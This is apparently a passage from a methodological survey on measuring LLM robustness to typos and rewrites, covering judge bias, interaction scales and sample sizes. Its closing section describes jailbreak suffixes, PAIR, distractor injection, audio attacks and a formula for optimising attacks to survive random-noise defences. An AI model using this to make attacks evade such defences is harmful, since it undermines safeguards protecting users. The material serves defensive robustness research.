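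*Brittlebench* also keeps the instruction fixed, but the changes may still make the model omit the tag that must contain its answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%, so if it did at least as well as guessing whenever it gave a readable letter, more than half of its replies didn't contain one.

In a separate analysis of typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning fell 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three kinds of change lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from a clean score of 78.6%. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference between the two losses, but the analyses also weight the benchmarks differently and may use different prompts, so the comparison is too rough to show how large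 a part.

The Harvard study of typos and second-language English, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, counted unreadable answers as wrong and did not let the model try again. It also limited replies on the multiple-choice and maths tests to 100 tokens. If a garbled question leads a model to write a longer solution, the limit may cut it off before the answer, and the measured loss would depend partly on the limit.

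Counting a missing answer letter as an error can be reasonable if software reads the reply, because the software can't use an answer it can't find. A person would still understand the reply. An experimenter can cover both cases by reporting the share of replies with a readable answer and the accuracy among those replies. Suppose that 98% of replies to clean prompts are readable and 82% of these are right, and that typos lower the figures to 85% and 80%. Overall accuracy falls 12 points, from 80% to 68%, mostly because fewer replies have a readable answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues more broadly that a drop in accuracy shows how far performance fell but not how the model failed.

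### Scoring open-ended answers

Replies to requests for advice or a poem can't be scored by matching an answer letter, so the Harvard study used three common scoring methods, one on each of its open-ended benchmarks. The last two columns show how much typos at the highest rate, 0.7 per word, lowered two models' scores, expressed as performance drop rates.

| Method | Benchmark | What the score is | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B |
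|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | IFEval | Share of replies that obey every checkable instruction | 33% | 33% |
| Ratings | MT-Bench | An LLM judge's mark from 0 to 5 | 5% | 13% |
| Pairwise preference | AlpacaFarm | 1 if an LLM judge prefers the reply to a fixed reference reply, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss | 1% | 17% |

GPT-5.2 and Llama are equally fragile when scored by rule checks, but when scored by preference, GPT-5.2 loses almost nothing and Llama loses a sixth of its score. The scoring method can't fully explain this difference because the benchmarks also contain different requests, but each method has features that raise or lower the measured loss.

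Rule checks are exact and repeatable, and a program can run them for free. They cover only what a program can verify, such as a word count or a required keyword, and don't measure the quality of the reply. IFEval also gives no credit for partial success. If a request has three instructions and the model's chance of following each one falls from 90% to 80%, its chance of following all three falls from 73% to 51%. A drop rate of 11% per instruction becomes 30% for the whole request.

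Ratings can cover any quality that the judge's instructions describe, but the scale is arbitrary. GPT-5.2's rating fell from 4.40 to 4.18 on a scale from 0 to 5. On a scale from 1 to 6, the same replies would have a smaller drop rate, so it is better to report the loss in points.

In pairwise preference scoring, a judge picks the better of two replies instead of rating them on a scale, so the result depends on which reply is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 against the reference replies on clean prompts. Replies that are preferred so often can get noticeably worse and still be preferred, so its loss of 0.009 doesn't show that its replies were as good with typos in the prompts. Comparing each reply with the same model's reply to the clean prompt would be a more sensitive test.

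### Checking the judge in every condition

Two of these methods use a language model as a judge, and the Harvard team compared its judgments with human ones. For MT-Bench, two team members rated 96 replies, 24 from each of the four conditions, for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. They averaged ratings that differed slightly and referred larger disagreements to a third member. The judge's scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.44 with the human scores and differed from them by 0.90 points on average. On AlpacaFarm, the judge and the team made the same choice in 69 of 96 comparisons (72%).

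For comparison, *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties were allowed. By that standard the AlpacaFarm judge did reasonably well, though it judged different replies. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier. The judge used by Hua and colleagues agreed with their students almost perfectly on most benchmarks, with an overall kappa of 0.92 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement).

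Overall agreement isn't what matters most for measuring degradation, which is a difference between two scores. If the judge's average error, or bias, is b₀ on clean prompts and b₁ on changed ones, then

$$\text{measured drop} = \text{true drop} + (b_0 - b_1)$$

The measured drop will be wrong if the judge scores replies too high in one condition and too low in another, even if its average error is zero. Scoring every reply half a point too high doesn't affect the drop, because the error cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

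In the MT-Bench audit, the judge's average error over all 96 replies was 0.00, but it scored replies to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than the team did and replies to prompts with typos 0.32 points lower. Taken at face value, the judge overstated the harm from typos by 0.69 points. The measured losses at the highest typo rate were only 0.22 to 0.52 points, so correcting for this error would eliminate them.

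The audit is too small to justify such a correction. The largest gap among the four conditions, 0.69 points, has a rough 95% margin of about half a point. The conditions also used different sets of 24 requests. The team rated replies to prompts with typos higher than replies to clean prompts, 4.08 against 3.29, almost certainly because of which requests happened to be in each group. It remains unclear whether the judge was biased, and therefore how much of the MT-Bench loss is real.

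For right-or-wrong verdicts, an experimenter can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect replies that it rejects. People label a sample of replies to estimate both. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will accept a share

$$m = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

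If q₁ is 0.95, q₀ is 0.90, and typos lower true accuracy from 80% to 70%, the judge accepts 78% of the replies to clean prompts and 69.5% of the replies to prompts with typos. The raw loss is therefore 8.5 points instead of 10, and the formula recovers the true accuracies. But suppose typos also make the judge stricter, lowering its sensitivity to 0.90. It then accepts 66% of the replies to prompts with typos, and an experimenter who applies the sensitivity measured on clean prompts gets a corrected accuracy of 65.9% and a loss of 14 points. The raw loss of 12 points is closer to the true 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models without justification, and the same argument applies to sharing one between conditions.

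A judge could easily score replies differently across conditions. If it reads the changed prompt along with the reply, typos may confuse it as they confuse the model under test, and an adversarial distractor may mislead both. Giving the judge the clean question instead avoids this. Replies can still differ in style, for instance by mentioning the typos, and the judge may raise or lower their scores as a result.

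Other variation comes from the choice of judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed on 76% of items. Measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that, over the same 1,600 summaries, one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The Harvard team's 0.44 is agreement with members of that team, so another panel might have given a different figure.

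*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, provides an example of a fuller audit. Three people labelled 200 replies from each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between people and judges, which a single overall figure would have hidden. Auditing ratings on a scale may take even more replies. With 24 replies, the margin of error for the Harvard judge's bias on clean prompts was about 0.45 points. Reducing it to 0.1, small enough to interpret a loss of 0.2 or 0.3, would take nearly 500 replies per condition, or fewer if the raters judged replies to the same requests in all four conditions.

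## Calculating the combined effect of two kinds of change

An experimenter can calculate the combined effect from the scores for the four conditions with one line of arithmetic. Interpreting the result is harder, because the same combined score can be better or worse than expected, depending on how the experimenter predicts it.

### The interaction score

The Harvard study, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested its second-language rewrites and typos on the same questions in all four conditions, with the same model settings and scoring method. Let s₀ be the clean score, s_A the score with the first change, s_B the score with the second, and s_AB the score with both. Each Δ is the fall from s₀. The interaction score is the sum of the separate drops minus the combined drop:

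$$\delta = (\Delta_A + \Delta_B) - \Delta_{AB} = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0$$

If δ is zero, the effects are additive. If δ is positive, the two changes together degrade the output by less than the sum of their separate effects (subadditive), and if δ is negative, they degrade it by more (superadditive).

On the maths problems of GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 76.9% with clean prompts, 54.5% with prompts rewritten based on the errors of Arabic speakers, 58.1% with severe typos (0.7 per word), and 37.2% with both. The rewrite alone lowered the score by 22.4 points and the typos alone by 18.8. If these drops added together, the combined score would be 35.7%. The measured score was 1.5 points higher, so δ is +1.5. Typos lowered the score by 17.3 points on rewritten prompts, compared with 18.8 on clean ones.

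### Three predictions from the same scores

Adding the drops assumes that typos lower the score by the same number of points whatever the starting score. They might instead lower it by the same proportion. Typos left Llama with 75.6% of its clean score, so if that proportion is constant, they should reduce a score of 54.5% to 41.2%. The measured score was 37.2%, which is 4.0 points worse than expected.

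A third method uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Llama's odds were 3.33 on clean prompts, 1.20 on rewrites and 1.39 with typos. Typos therefore multiplied the odds by 0.42. Applying the same factor to the rewrites gives odds of 0.50, or a score of 33.3%, and the measured score is now 3.9 points better than expected. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. The three predictions are

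$$\text{adding drops: } s_A + s_B - s_0 \qquad \text{retained shares: } \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}$$

$$\text{log-odds: } \operatorname{logit}(\hat s_{AB}) = \operatorname{logit}(s_A) + \operatorname{logit}(s_B) - \operatorname{logit}(s_0), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where ŝ_AB is the predicted score. Epidemiologists have long faced the same choice when two exposures affect one disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, relate these scales to three standard statistical models: linear, log-linear and logistic.

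The first two predictions differ by a simple amount:

$$\frac{s_A s_B}{s_0} - (s_A + s_B - s_0) = \frac{\Delta_A \Delta_B}{s_0}$$

For Llama, the gap between the two predictions is 22.4 × 18.8 / 76.9, or 5.5 points. If both changes lower the score, the predictions differ, so the measured score must show an interaction on at least one of the two scales. The lecture notes *Interaction 2023* (2023) state this as a general rule and recommend reporting both scales. The choice of scale hardly matters for mild changes. For example, drops of 2 and 5 points from a clean score of 80 give predictions only 0.1 points apart.

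The table shows the results of applying all three methods to the four models in the Harvard study, again with the Arabic-based rewrite and severe typos. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Rewrite | Typos | Both, measured | Adding drops | Retained shares | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 69.6 | 88.9 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 46.4 |
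| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 44.0 | 41.1 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 41.2 | 33.3 |

Predictions from retained shares are too high for every model, and predictions from log-odds are too low. Adding the drops gives a prediction within 3 points of the actual score for every model. The log-odds prediction for GPT-5.2 is almost 19 points too low because its clean score is so close to 100%. Typos raised its error rate from 3.2% to 9.0%, which triples the odds of an error. Tripling the odds again on the rewrites, where it already got 28% wrong, would lower its score by 26 points, but the typos lowered it by only 7.

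### When each scale is apt

Adding the drops in accuracy directly shows how many more wrong answers there will be, which is what someone who has to deal with them wants to know. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes reporting guidelines for medical studies that describe a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions, for much the same reason.

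Multiplying the retained shares is a natural way to predict the combined effect when each change independently makes questions unanswerable at random. If typos make a quarter of all questions unanswerable, they should also make unanswerable about a quarter of the questions that survived the rewrite. This may apply to part of the Harvard data, since its raters found that many prompts had lost information.

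Log-odds suit a different mechanism, in which each change reduces the model's margin in favour of the right answer by a fixed amount. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) provides some evidence for this within single outputs. It reports that when a prompt contains several cues, their effects on the logit of the model's output largely add up. But a benchmark score pools many questions with different margins. If a rewrite makes a quarter of the questions unanswerable and leaves the others easy, the log-odds of the overall score fall steeply even though the margins on the other questions haven't changed. That could explain the poor predictions for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. An experimenter could test the margin explanation using the model's probabilities for each question, where they are available.

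An interaction can also change sign between scales, as it does for Llama. Uri Simonsohn warned in a 2017 post on the blog Data Colada that a positive interaction in a logit model need not mean a positive effect on the outcome. If a paper reports only a logit coefficient, readers therefore can't tell whether the combined condition produced more or fewer errors than expected from the separate drops.

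The floor set by guessing distorts all three scales. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test and 40% under either change alone. For both changes together, adding the drops predicts 10%, multiplying the retained shares predicts 23%, and adding the log-odds changes predicts 16%. All three are below the 25% expected from guessing. If the measured score is 30%, the interaction score from adding the drops is +20 points, so each change seems to reduce the harm from the other. Subtracting the guessing score first corrects this. The model scores 45 points above chance on clean prompts and 15 under either change, so each change leaves a third of the original margin. Both together should leave a ninth, or 5 points, which predicts the measured score of 30%.

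### Results on six benchmarks

The Harvard study combined rewrites based on eight first languages with three typo rates, so each of its four models faced 24 combined conditions per benchmark. Three of the benchmarks are closed, meaning that each question has one correct answer: MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The other three are open-ended: MT-Bench, IFEval and AlpacaFarm. These are the mean interaction scores over all models and conditions:

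| Benchmark | Mean interaction | Combined loss compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.2 points | Smaller |
| HellaSwag | +0.9 points | Slightly smaller |
| GSM8K | +0.1 points | About equal |
| IFEval | +1.0 points | About equal |
| AlpacaFarm | −1.8 points | Slightly larger |
| MT-Bench | −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 5 | About equal, but models differ |

Combining the two changes usually did more harm than either change alone. On the closed benchmarks, however, the combined harm was close to or below the sum of the separate harms.

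Nearly all of the MMLU figure comes from Llama, whose mean interaction was +11.2 points, compared with −0.05 to +1.3 for the other models. Llama's interaction scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so the interaction must have been large even at the lightest typo rate. This looks more like a fixed loss from any change to the clean prompt than a floor effect, which should grow as typos become more severe. Adding the separate drops would count that fixed loss twice. An unusually high clean score would produce the same pattern, because all 24 interaction scores for a model use the same clean score.

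The GSM8K average hides a difference between large and small models. With severe typos, the mean interaction was −1.2 points for GPT-5.2 and −1.5 for DeepSeek, but +0.7 for Qwen and +2.1 for Llama. The two smaller models lost far more to typos alone and had less accuracy left to lose. None of the 96 combinations of model, rewrite and typo rate differed from an additive effect by more than 4.0 points. The study gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points for these scores, which must be an error because its table of accuracies implies about 1.5.

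On the open-ended benchmarks, the results depend more on the model and the scoring method. All four models had slightly negative interactions on AlpacaFarm, from −0.8 to −2.7 points. With severe typos, Llama's score there fell by 24.4 points, compared with a sum of 21.1. On MT-Bench, the mean was +0.12 for Qwen and −0.15 for DeepSeek. These differences are too small to trust, because an interaction score inherits the LLM judge's bias in all four conditions:

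$$\text{measured } \delta = \text{true } \delta + (b_{AB} - b_A - b_B + b_0)$$

Each b is the judge's average error in one condition. In the study's audit of MT-Bench, these errors combine to +0.69, several times the size of any model's interaction. Because the audit was small, the margin of error is about one point either way, far too wide to show whether the true interactions are positive or negative.

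On the closed tasks, the limit of 100 tokens per reply can raise or lower the interaction. The interaction rises if each change alone pushes the same long solutions over the limit, because the two sets of lost questions overlap. If a solution exceeds the limit only when both changes are applied, the interaction falls. The study also reports only descriptive statistics. It gives standard deviations to show how much the interaction varied between conditions, but does not test whether a given interaction differs from zero.

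### What an interaction of zero can hide

The same average can come from very different results on individual questions. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) compared matched cases one by one for AI models that control robots. They call a case an emergent failure if the robot succeeds under each change alone but fails when all the changes occur together. A case is a compensated success if the robot fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together.

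For two changes to a prompt, these categories account for the whole interaction score, provided that neither change corrects an answer that was wrong on the clean prompt:

$$\delta = \text{overlap} + \text{compensated successes} - \text{emergent failures}$$

Overlap is the share of questions that both changes spoil when applied separately. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, typos spoil 10 of these, a rewrite spoils 20, and 5 are in both groups. If the combined score is 50, δ is zero because 80 − 10 − 20 = 50. Yet the model could have failed 8 questions that it answered correctly under each change alone, and recovered 3 that it had missed under one of them (5 + 3 − 8 = 0). Testing the changes separately would not have revealed those 8 failures.

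In the robot study, one model had emergent failures in 13.5% of 400 matched cases and compensated successes in 13.75%, so the two almost cancelled out. This model's outputs were not random, so chance variation between runs can't explain these cases. The study tested six changes to cameras, lighting and movement rather than typos in a prompt, but the same calculation applies to language models. A language experiment can report both rates without further runs, because it already collects the answers needed to calculate them. If the model picks its words at random, rerunning the conditions shows how many of these cases are due to chance.

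### Order and overlap between edits

The order of two edits can change the resulting prompt. Suppose an experimenter adds a persona ("I am a nurse") and typos. The typos can corrupt the persona only if they are added after it. In the Harvard study, the typos always came after the rewrite. If they had come before it, the language model doing the rewriting might have corrected some of them.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added informal spelling and typos to passages, removed punctuation, and asked four LLM judges whether each passage favoured one of two people or neither. They had to fix the order of these changes because their software used a dictionary to turn "you" into "u", which fails if a typo has already altered the word. They applied informal spelling first, typos second and punctuation changes last, a sequence that they say also mirrors how people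 produce such text.

They also measured how much of the text each step changed. At the strength they consider realistic, the shares of tokens altered by each of the three kinds of noise alone add up to 69%. Applied together, the three kinds altered only 47% of tokens, because later edits often hit words that earlier ones had already changed. Adding the separate effects should therefore overstate the combined harm.

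The results fit this. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when the passages contained noise.

| Judge | Punctuation | Informal spelling | Typos | Sum | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 12.3 |

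The mixture changed more verdicts than any of its three parts, but for every judge it changed far fewer than the sum of the three. These results are clearly subadditive on the additive scale, although Ryu and colleagues conclude that the effect of noise compounds and that layering does more than add up the damage. Part of the gap for GPT-5.4 may arise because the judge changes some verdicts whenever it is given the same passage again. The sum would count those changes three times, and the combined figure would count them once.

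### The paired changes in *Brittlebench*

Romanou and colleagues found much larger combined losses. They applied pairs of changes, one after the other, to MMLU questions for a single model, Qwen3 8B, and checked that the second change didn't overwrite the first. Most pairs did more harm than one change alone, and the worst pair lowered accuracy by about 45%. Swapping the order of the same two changes could produce quite different losses. They found little sign that one change systematically offset another.

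This 45% is probably a drop in percentage points, like the paper's other losses. If Qwen3 8B's clean score on MMLU was close to its six-benchmark average of 78.5%, it answered only about a third of the questions correctly under the worst pair of changes, not far above guessing. Averaged over six benchmarks, its two largest losses from single changes were 16.5 points for added quotation marks and 8.5 for typos, or 25 in total. If its losses on MMLU were similar, a 45-point drop would be strongly superadditive.

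The Harvard study found almost no interaction on MMLU for another Qwen model, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Harvard study | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 7B, among four | Qwen3 8B only |
| Changes | A second-language rewrite, then typos | Many pairs, including padding, added context and spacing, in both orders |
| Limit on length | 100 new tokens per reply | 32,768 tokens |
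| Form of the answer | One answer in the required format | Free reasoning, then a letter inside a special tag |
| Main result | Average interaction over 24 conditions | Loss for each pair, up to about 45% |

The last row matters most because the average of 24 interactions and the largest of many losses measure different things, so both results could be true of the same model. One pair of changes could be disastrous even if most pairs are nearly additive. The answer format may also contribute to the difference, since a second change could make many more replies omit the tag. To find out whether the studies really disagree, someone would have to test the same pair of changes on the same model with the same scoring.

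### An early experiment without matched prompts

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024) had combined rewording and typing errors two years earlier in *E-Bench*. They took 805 requests of the kind people send to chatbots and reworded 600 of them by paraphrasing, simplifying or making them more colloquial, then added one typing error for every ten words. GPT-4 judged how often each of six models gave a better reply than an older model.

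Paraphrasing alone lowered the average win rate from 81.9% to 77.1%, typing errors alone lowered it by 11.9 points, and the two together lowered it to 44.6%. If the separate drops had simply added up, the win rate would have been 65.3%. The actual rate was about 21 points lower than that, a far stronger interaction than any in the Harvard study.

However, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of typing errors alone on the other 205 requests. They chose these requests at random, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to account for 21 points, but the errors may have been more damaging in one set than in the other. The tools that produced the errors were designed for attacks and normally search for harmful edits, so it is also unclear whether these errors count as small input changes. The paper reports a drop of 32.5 points for typing errors added to paraphrases, but measures it from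 the paraphrased prompt. The combined drop from the original prompt is 37.3 points. All six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, are now several generations old.

### When the separate changes help

An interaction can be large and negative even if the combined prompt does almost no harm. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied three ordinary parts of a programming request: the output format, the persona assigned to the model and the urgency of the wording. Each had three levels, giving 27 versions of each of the 164 problems.

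With plain prompts, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems. The separate effects of asking for the data format JSON, assigning an expert persona and stressing moderate urgency added up to a gain of 11.6 points, which predicts a score of 85.4% for all three together. The model actually scored 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues call this 12.2-point gap "super-additive degradation", but most of it is an expected improvement that did not occur, since the model scored only 0.6 points lower than with the plain prompt. For the larger GPT-4o, none of the eight triple combinations scored below the plain prompt, although the average interaction was −4.2 points. Two models from the newer GPT-4.1 family had slightly positive average interactions.

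Adding the separate effects can also predict a score above the maximum, which is meaningless. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only 59.8% with the plain prompt, and each kind of constraint alone raised this by 20 to 30 points. Adding three such gains predicts a score of about 120% or more, so the researchers were right to leave this model out of their interaction analysis.

### Why interactions need more data

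If the four scores have independent sampling errors, each with a standard error of σ, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta_B) = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 1.41\,\sigma \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\delta) = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = 2\,\sigma$$

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring an interaction as precisely as a single drop takes twice as many questions in each condition. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the drops. An interaction half as large as the drop needs half the standard error to be equally clear, so measuring it takes eight times as many questions in each condition as measuring the drop.

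A widely repeated rule gives a factor of 16 instead of eight. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the rule compares the interaction with a main effect, which here would be the average of the typo loss on clean prompts and the typo loss on rewritten ones. This average uses all four scores, and its standard error is σ, half that of the interaction. The interaction therefore needs four times as much data if it is as large as the main effect, and 16 times as much if it is half as large. The factor of eight applies to an interaction half as large as a single drop from the clean score.

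Assuming 1,000 questions and independent errors, the 18.8-point drop in Llama's GSM8K score from typos would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.0 points, so it would be clearly distinguishable from zero. The interaction of +1.5 points would have a margin of 5.9 points, so its true value could easily be zero or negative.

Using the same questions in all four conditions helps, as it does for a single drop. For each question, the experimenter scores every answer as 1 or 0 and calculates

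$$d_i = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0$$

The mean of these values is δ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Suppose d is 0 for 760 of 1,000 questions, +1 for 130, −1 for 100, +2 for 5 and −2 for 5. The interaction is then +3.0 points with a margin of error of 3.2 points, which is still just short of clear evidence of an interaction. With the same variability, reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 4,600 questions.

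Testing more combinations on the same questions is no substitute for testing new questions. Ryu and colleagues used 3,822 passages from only 42 question templates, so they repeated their main comparison by template to check that a few templates hadn't produced the result. Combinations that use the same clean score also share any error in it. In the programming study, each predicted score is the sum of three single-constraint scores minus twice the clean score. If chance lowered GPT-4o-mini's clean score by 3 points, all eight of its interactions would look 6 points more negative. All eight were negative, averaging −7.6 points, but because they share a clean score, they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

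The choice of typos also adds uncertainty. Ryu and colleagues generated their combined noise four times, with different random words affected, and the share of Llama's verdicts that changed ranged from 10.9% to 12.4%. That 1.5-point difference is as large as the GSM8K interaction in the worked example, so detecting an effect of that size requires several random versions of each change as well as more questions.

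## Whether small changes strengthen or weaken an attack

Typos in an attacked prompt make the question harder to read, which reduces the model's margin in favour of the right answer, but they can also damage the attack. Experiments that combine two ordinary changes don't settle which effect is larger, because neither change depends on an exact string of characters, as an attack can.

Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 units of log-odds, typos take away 1 unit, and an attack takes away 2.5. Either change alone leaves the answer right. If the attack keeps its full effect when typos are added, the two together take away 3.5 units and the answer becomes wrong. If the typos halve the attack's effect, the two take away 2.25 units and the answer stays right. The combination succeeds if the attack keeps more than 80% of its effect, since (3 − 1)/2.5 = 0.8.

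### Strings that depend on exact tokens

A reader can recover "doctor" from "doctro" because the rest of the sentence provides clues, and the same is largely true of language models. When Zhuo and colleagues split each word of GSM8K problems at a random point, so that the model received the wrong tokens, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%. A meaningless attack string found by search provides no such clues. It works because of the particular tokens it produces, and one typo can replace several of them.

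The best-known evidence comes from attacks that make a model answer forbidden requests. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly changed characters in suffixes optimised by gradient search against two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The paper's text reports this for inserted characters and for replaced blocks of adjacent characters, while a figure caption reports it for characters replaced one by one. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the forbidden content, so the result shows how fragile the suffixes were but doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

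Later tests found a more gradual decline. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in such suffixes and fitted the success rate with

$$\text{success}(k) = a\,e^{-bk} + c$$

where k is the number of changed characters. The reasoning is that a suffix contains some critical characters. If each change has a probability p of hitting one, the attack escapes k changes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is an exponential decline with b = −ln(1 − p). The constant c is the success that remains however many characters change. Their fitted values for Llama 2 give these success rates:

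| Characters changed | Replaced one by one | Replaced as a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The fits are only approximate. The two columns should start at the same value, since an unchanged suffix is the same in both, but they don't. The fits imply that each scattered change has about a 31% chance of breaking the attack, compared with 11% for each additional character in a block, which can miss the critical characters altogether.

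These suffixes were probably around 100 characters long, the length that Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume in their calculations. If so, changing 10% of the characters would leave a success rate of 2% to 10%, somewhat higher than Robey and colleagues found. Most people mistype far fewer than 10% of characters. A careful typist might make one error per 100 characters, and by the same fit a single change leaves about 70% of the attack's original success rate.

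Noise may also leave the attack unchanged. When a customer pastes in a passage that contains an attack, the customer's typos are only in the text they typed, so the attack keeps its exact characters. Those typos could still weaken an attack string optimised for the clean prompt, but tests that alter only the suffix don't measure this.

### Added noise in speech models

The sizes of an attack and random noise can be compared more closely in audio, because both are small changes to the same waveform. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) optimised barely audible changes to recordings so that speech models would keep talking. They counted an attack as successful if the response reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. In the main test, the attack succeeded for 87% of recordings with one model and 84% with another. Responses to clean recordings and to recordings with only random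 noise never reached the limit.

The researchers then added random noise to the attacked recordings. The attack still worked with small amounts of noise, but it weakened gradually as the noise approached the size of the attack's own changes. The noise level at which it weakened differed between models, because the researchers set the noise relative to the largest change the attack was allowed to make, and the actual changes were sometimes smaller. MP3 compression also weakened the attack, probably because it discards fine detail in the sound.

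This attack wastes computing time but leaves the content of the answer mostly intact. Much of the extra output was silence, and a judge model gave the attacked responses an average of 4.75 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and quality of the normal ones. The result shows that noise can disrupt an optimised signal, but not whether an answer would get better or worse. The comparison of sizes also doesn't apply to text, because letters can't change by tiny amounts.

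### Attacks that work through meaning

Other attacks rely on the meaning of the added text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a forbidden request to make it more persuasive. As more characters were changed, PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than that of the optimised suffixes and levelled off at a higher value. A request can still be persuasive with a few misspellings. They tested two models with 7 billion parameters and again measured whether the models produced forbidden content.

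Distractors meant to lower accuracy should behave similarly. One CatAttack sentence suggests that an answer "might be around 175". A typo in "around" would leave that suggestion intact, as would a paraphrase that replaced most of the words. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that even simple distractors at the end of a prompt lowered accuracy by up to 60%. Typos would plausibly leave most of this loss in place and add their own, but the PAIR result supports that only by analogy. Rewording could also remove a misleading emphasis, which might make the distractor less effective.

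### Less margin for error

If noise leaves an attack intact, it should make the attack more effective by shrinking the model's margin. In the French typing tests, typos could shrink the margin even when the answer stayed right, and a weaker attack may then be enough to change the answer.

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that read images along with text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, added slight random noise to the images and left the text prompts unchanged. InternVL2-8B's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 59.9% to 54.4%. On separate prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, its share of toxic responses rose from 50.5% to 57.2%. Two other models also scored lower on helpfulness and gave more toxic responses. For one of them, MiniGPT-4, the toxic share rose from 34.8% to 44.1%.

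The noise in this experiment was in the image, so it couldn't damage the difficult text prompts. The set-up is roughly like having typos in one part of a prompt and an attack in another. But the prompts came from a fixed collection and weren't optimised against these models, and the experiment measured toxicity rather than correctness. It shows that random noise can push a model further towards a failure that was already likely, but not that noise strengthens an optimised attack.

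### Attackers who expect noise

An attacker who knows that a prompt will contain noise can prepare for it. Instead of looking for the edit that does most damage to one exact prompt, the attacker looks for the one that does most damage on average over many noisy versions:

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f(n_j(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Each nⱼ is a different random sample of noise, such as a new set of typos, and m is the number of samples. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for an ordinary search.

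Suppose prefix A causes a wrong answer every time on the clean prompt but only 10% of the time when the prompt has typos, while prefix B causes one 70% of the time on the clean prompt and 60% with typos. An attacker who searches on the clean prompt chooses A, and adding typos then seems to remove nine-tenths of the damage. An attacker who averages over noisy versions of the prompt chooses B, and typos reduce its success rate only slightly. Because the model is the same in both cases, testing A alone would show only that A is fragile, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that typos protect the model.

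Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, applied this method to sound. When a recording is played through a loudspeaker, a microphone picks it up shifted in time and mixed with other sounds. At each step of the optimisation, they therefore shifted the attack by a random amount, added noise and masked parts of it, then adjusted the attack so that it would still work after these changes. They report that attacks made this way still work when played through the air.

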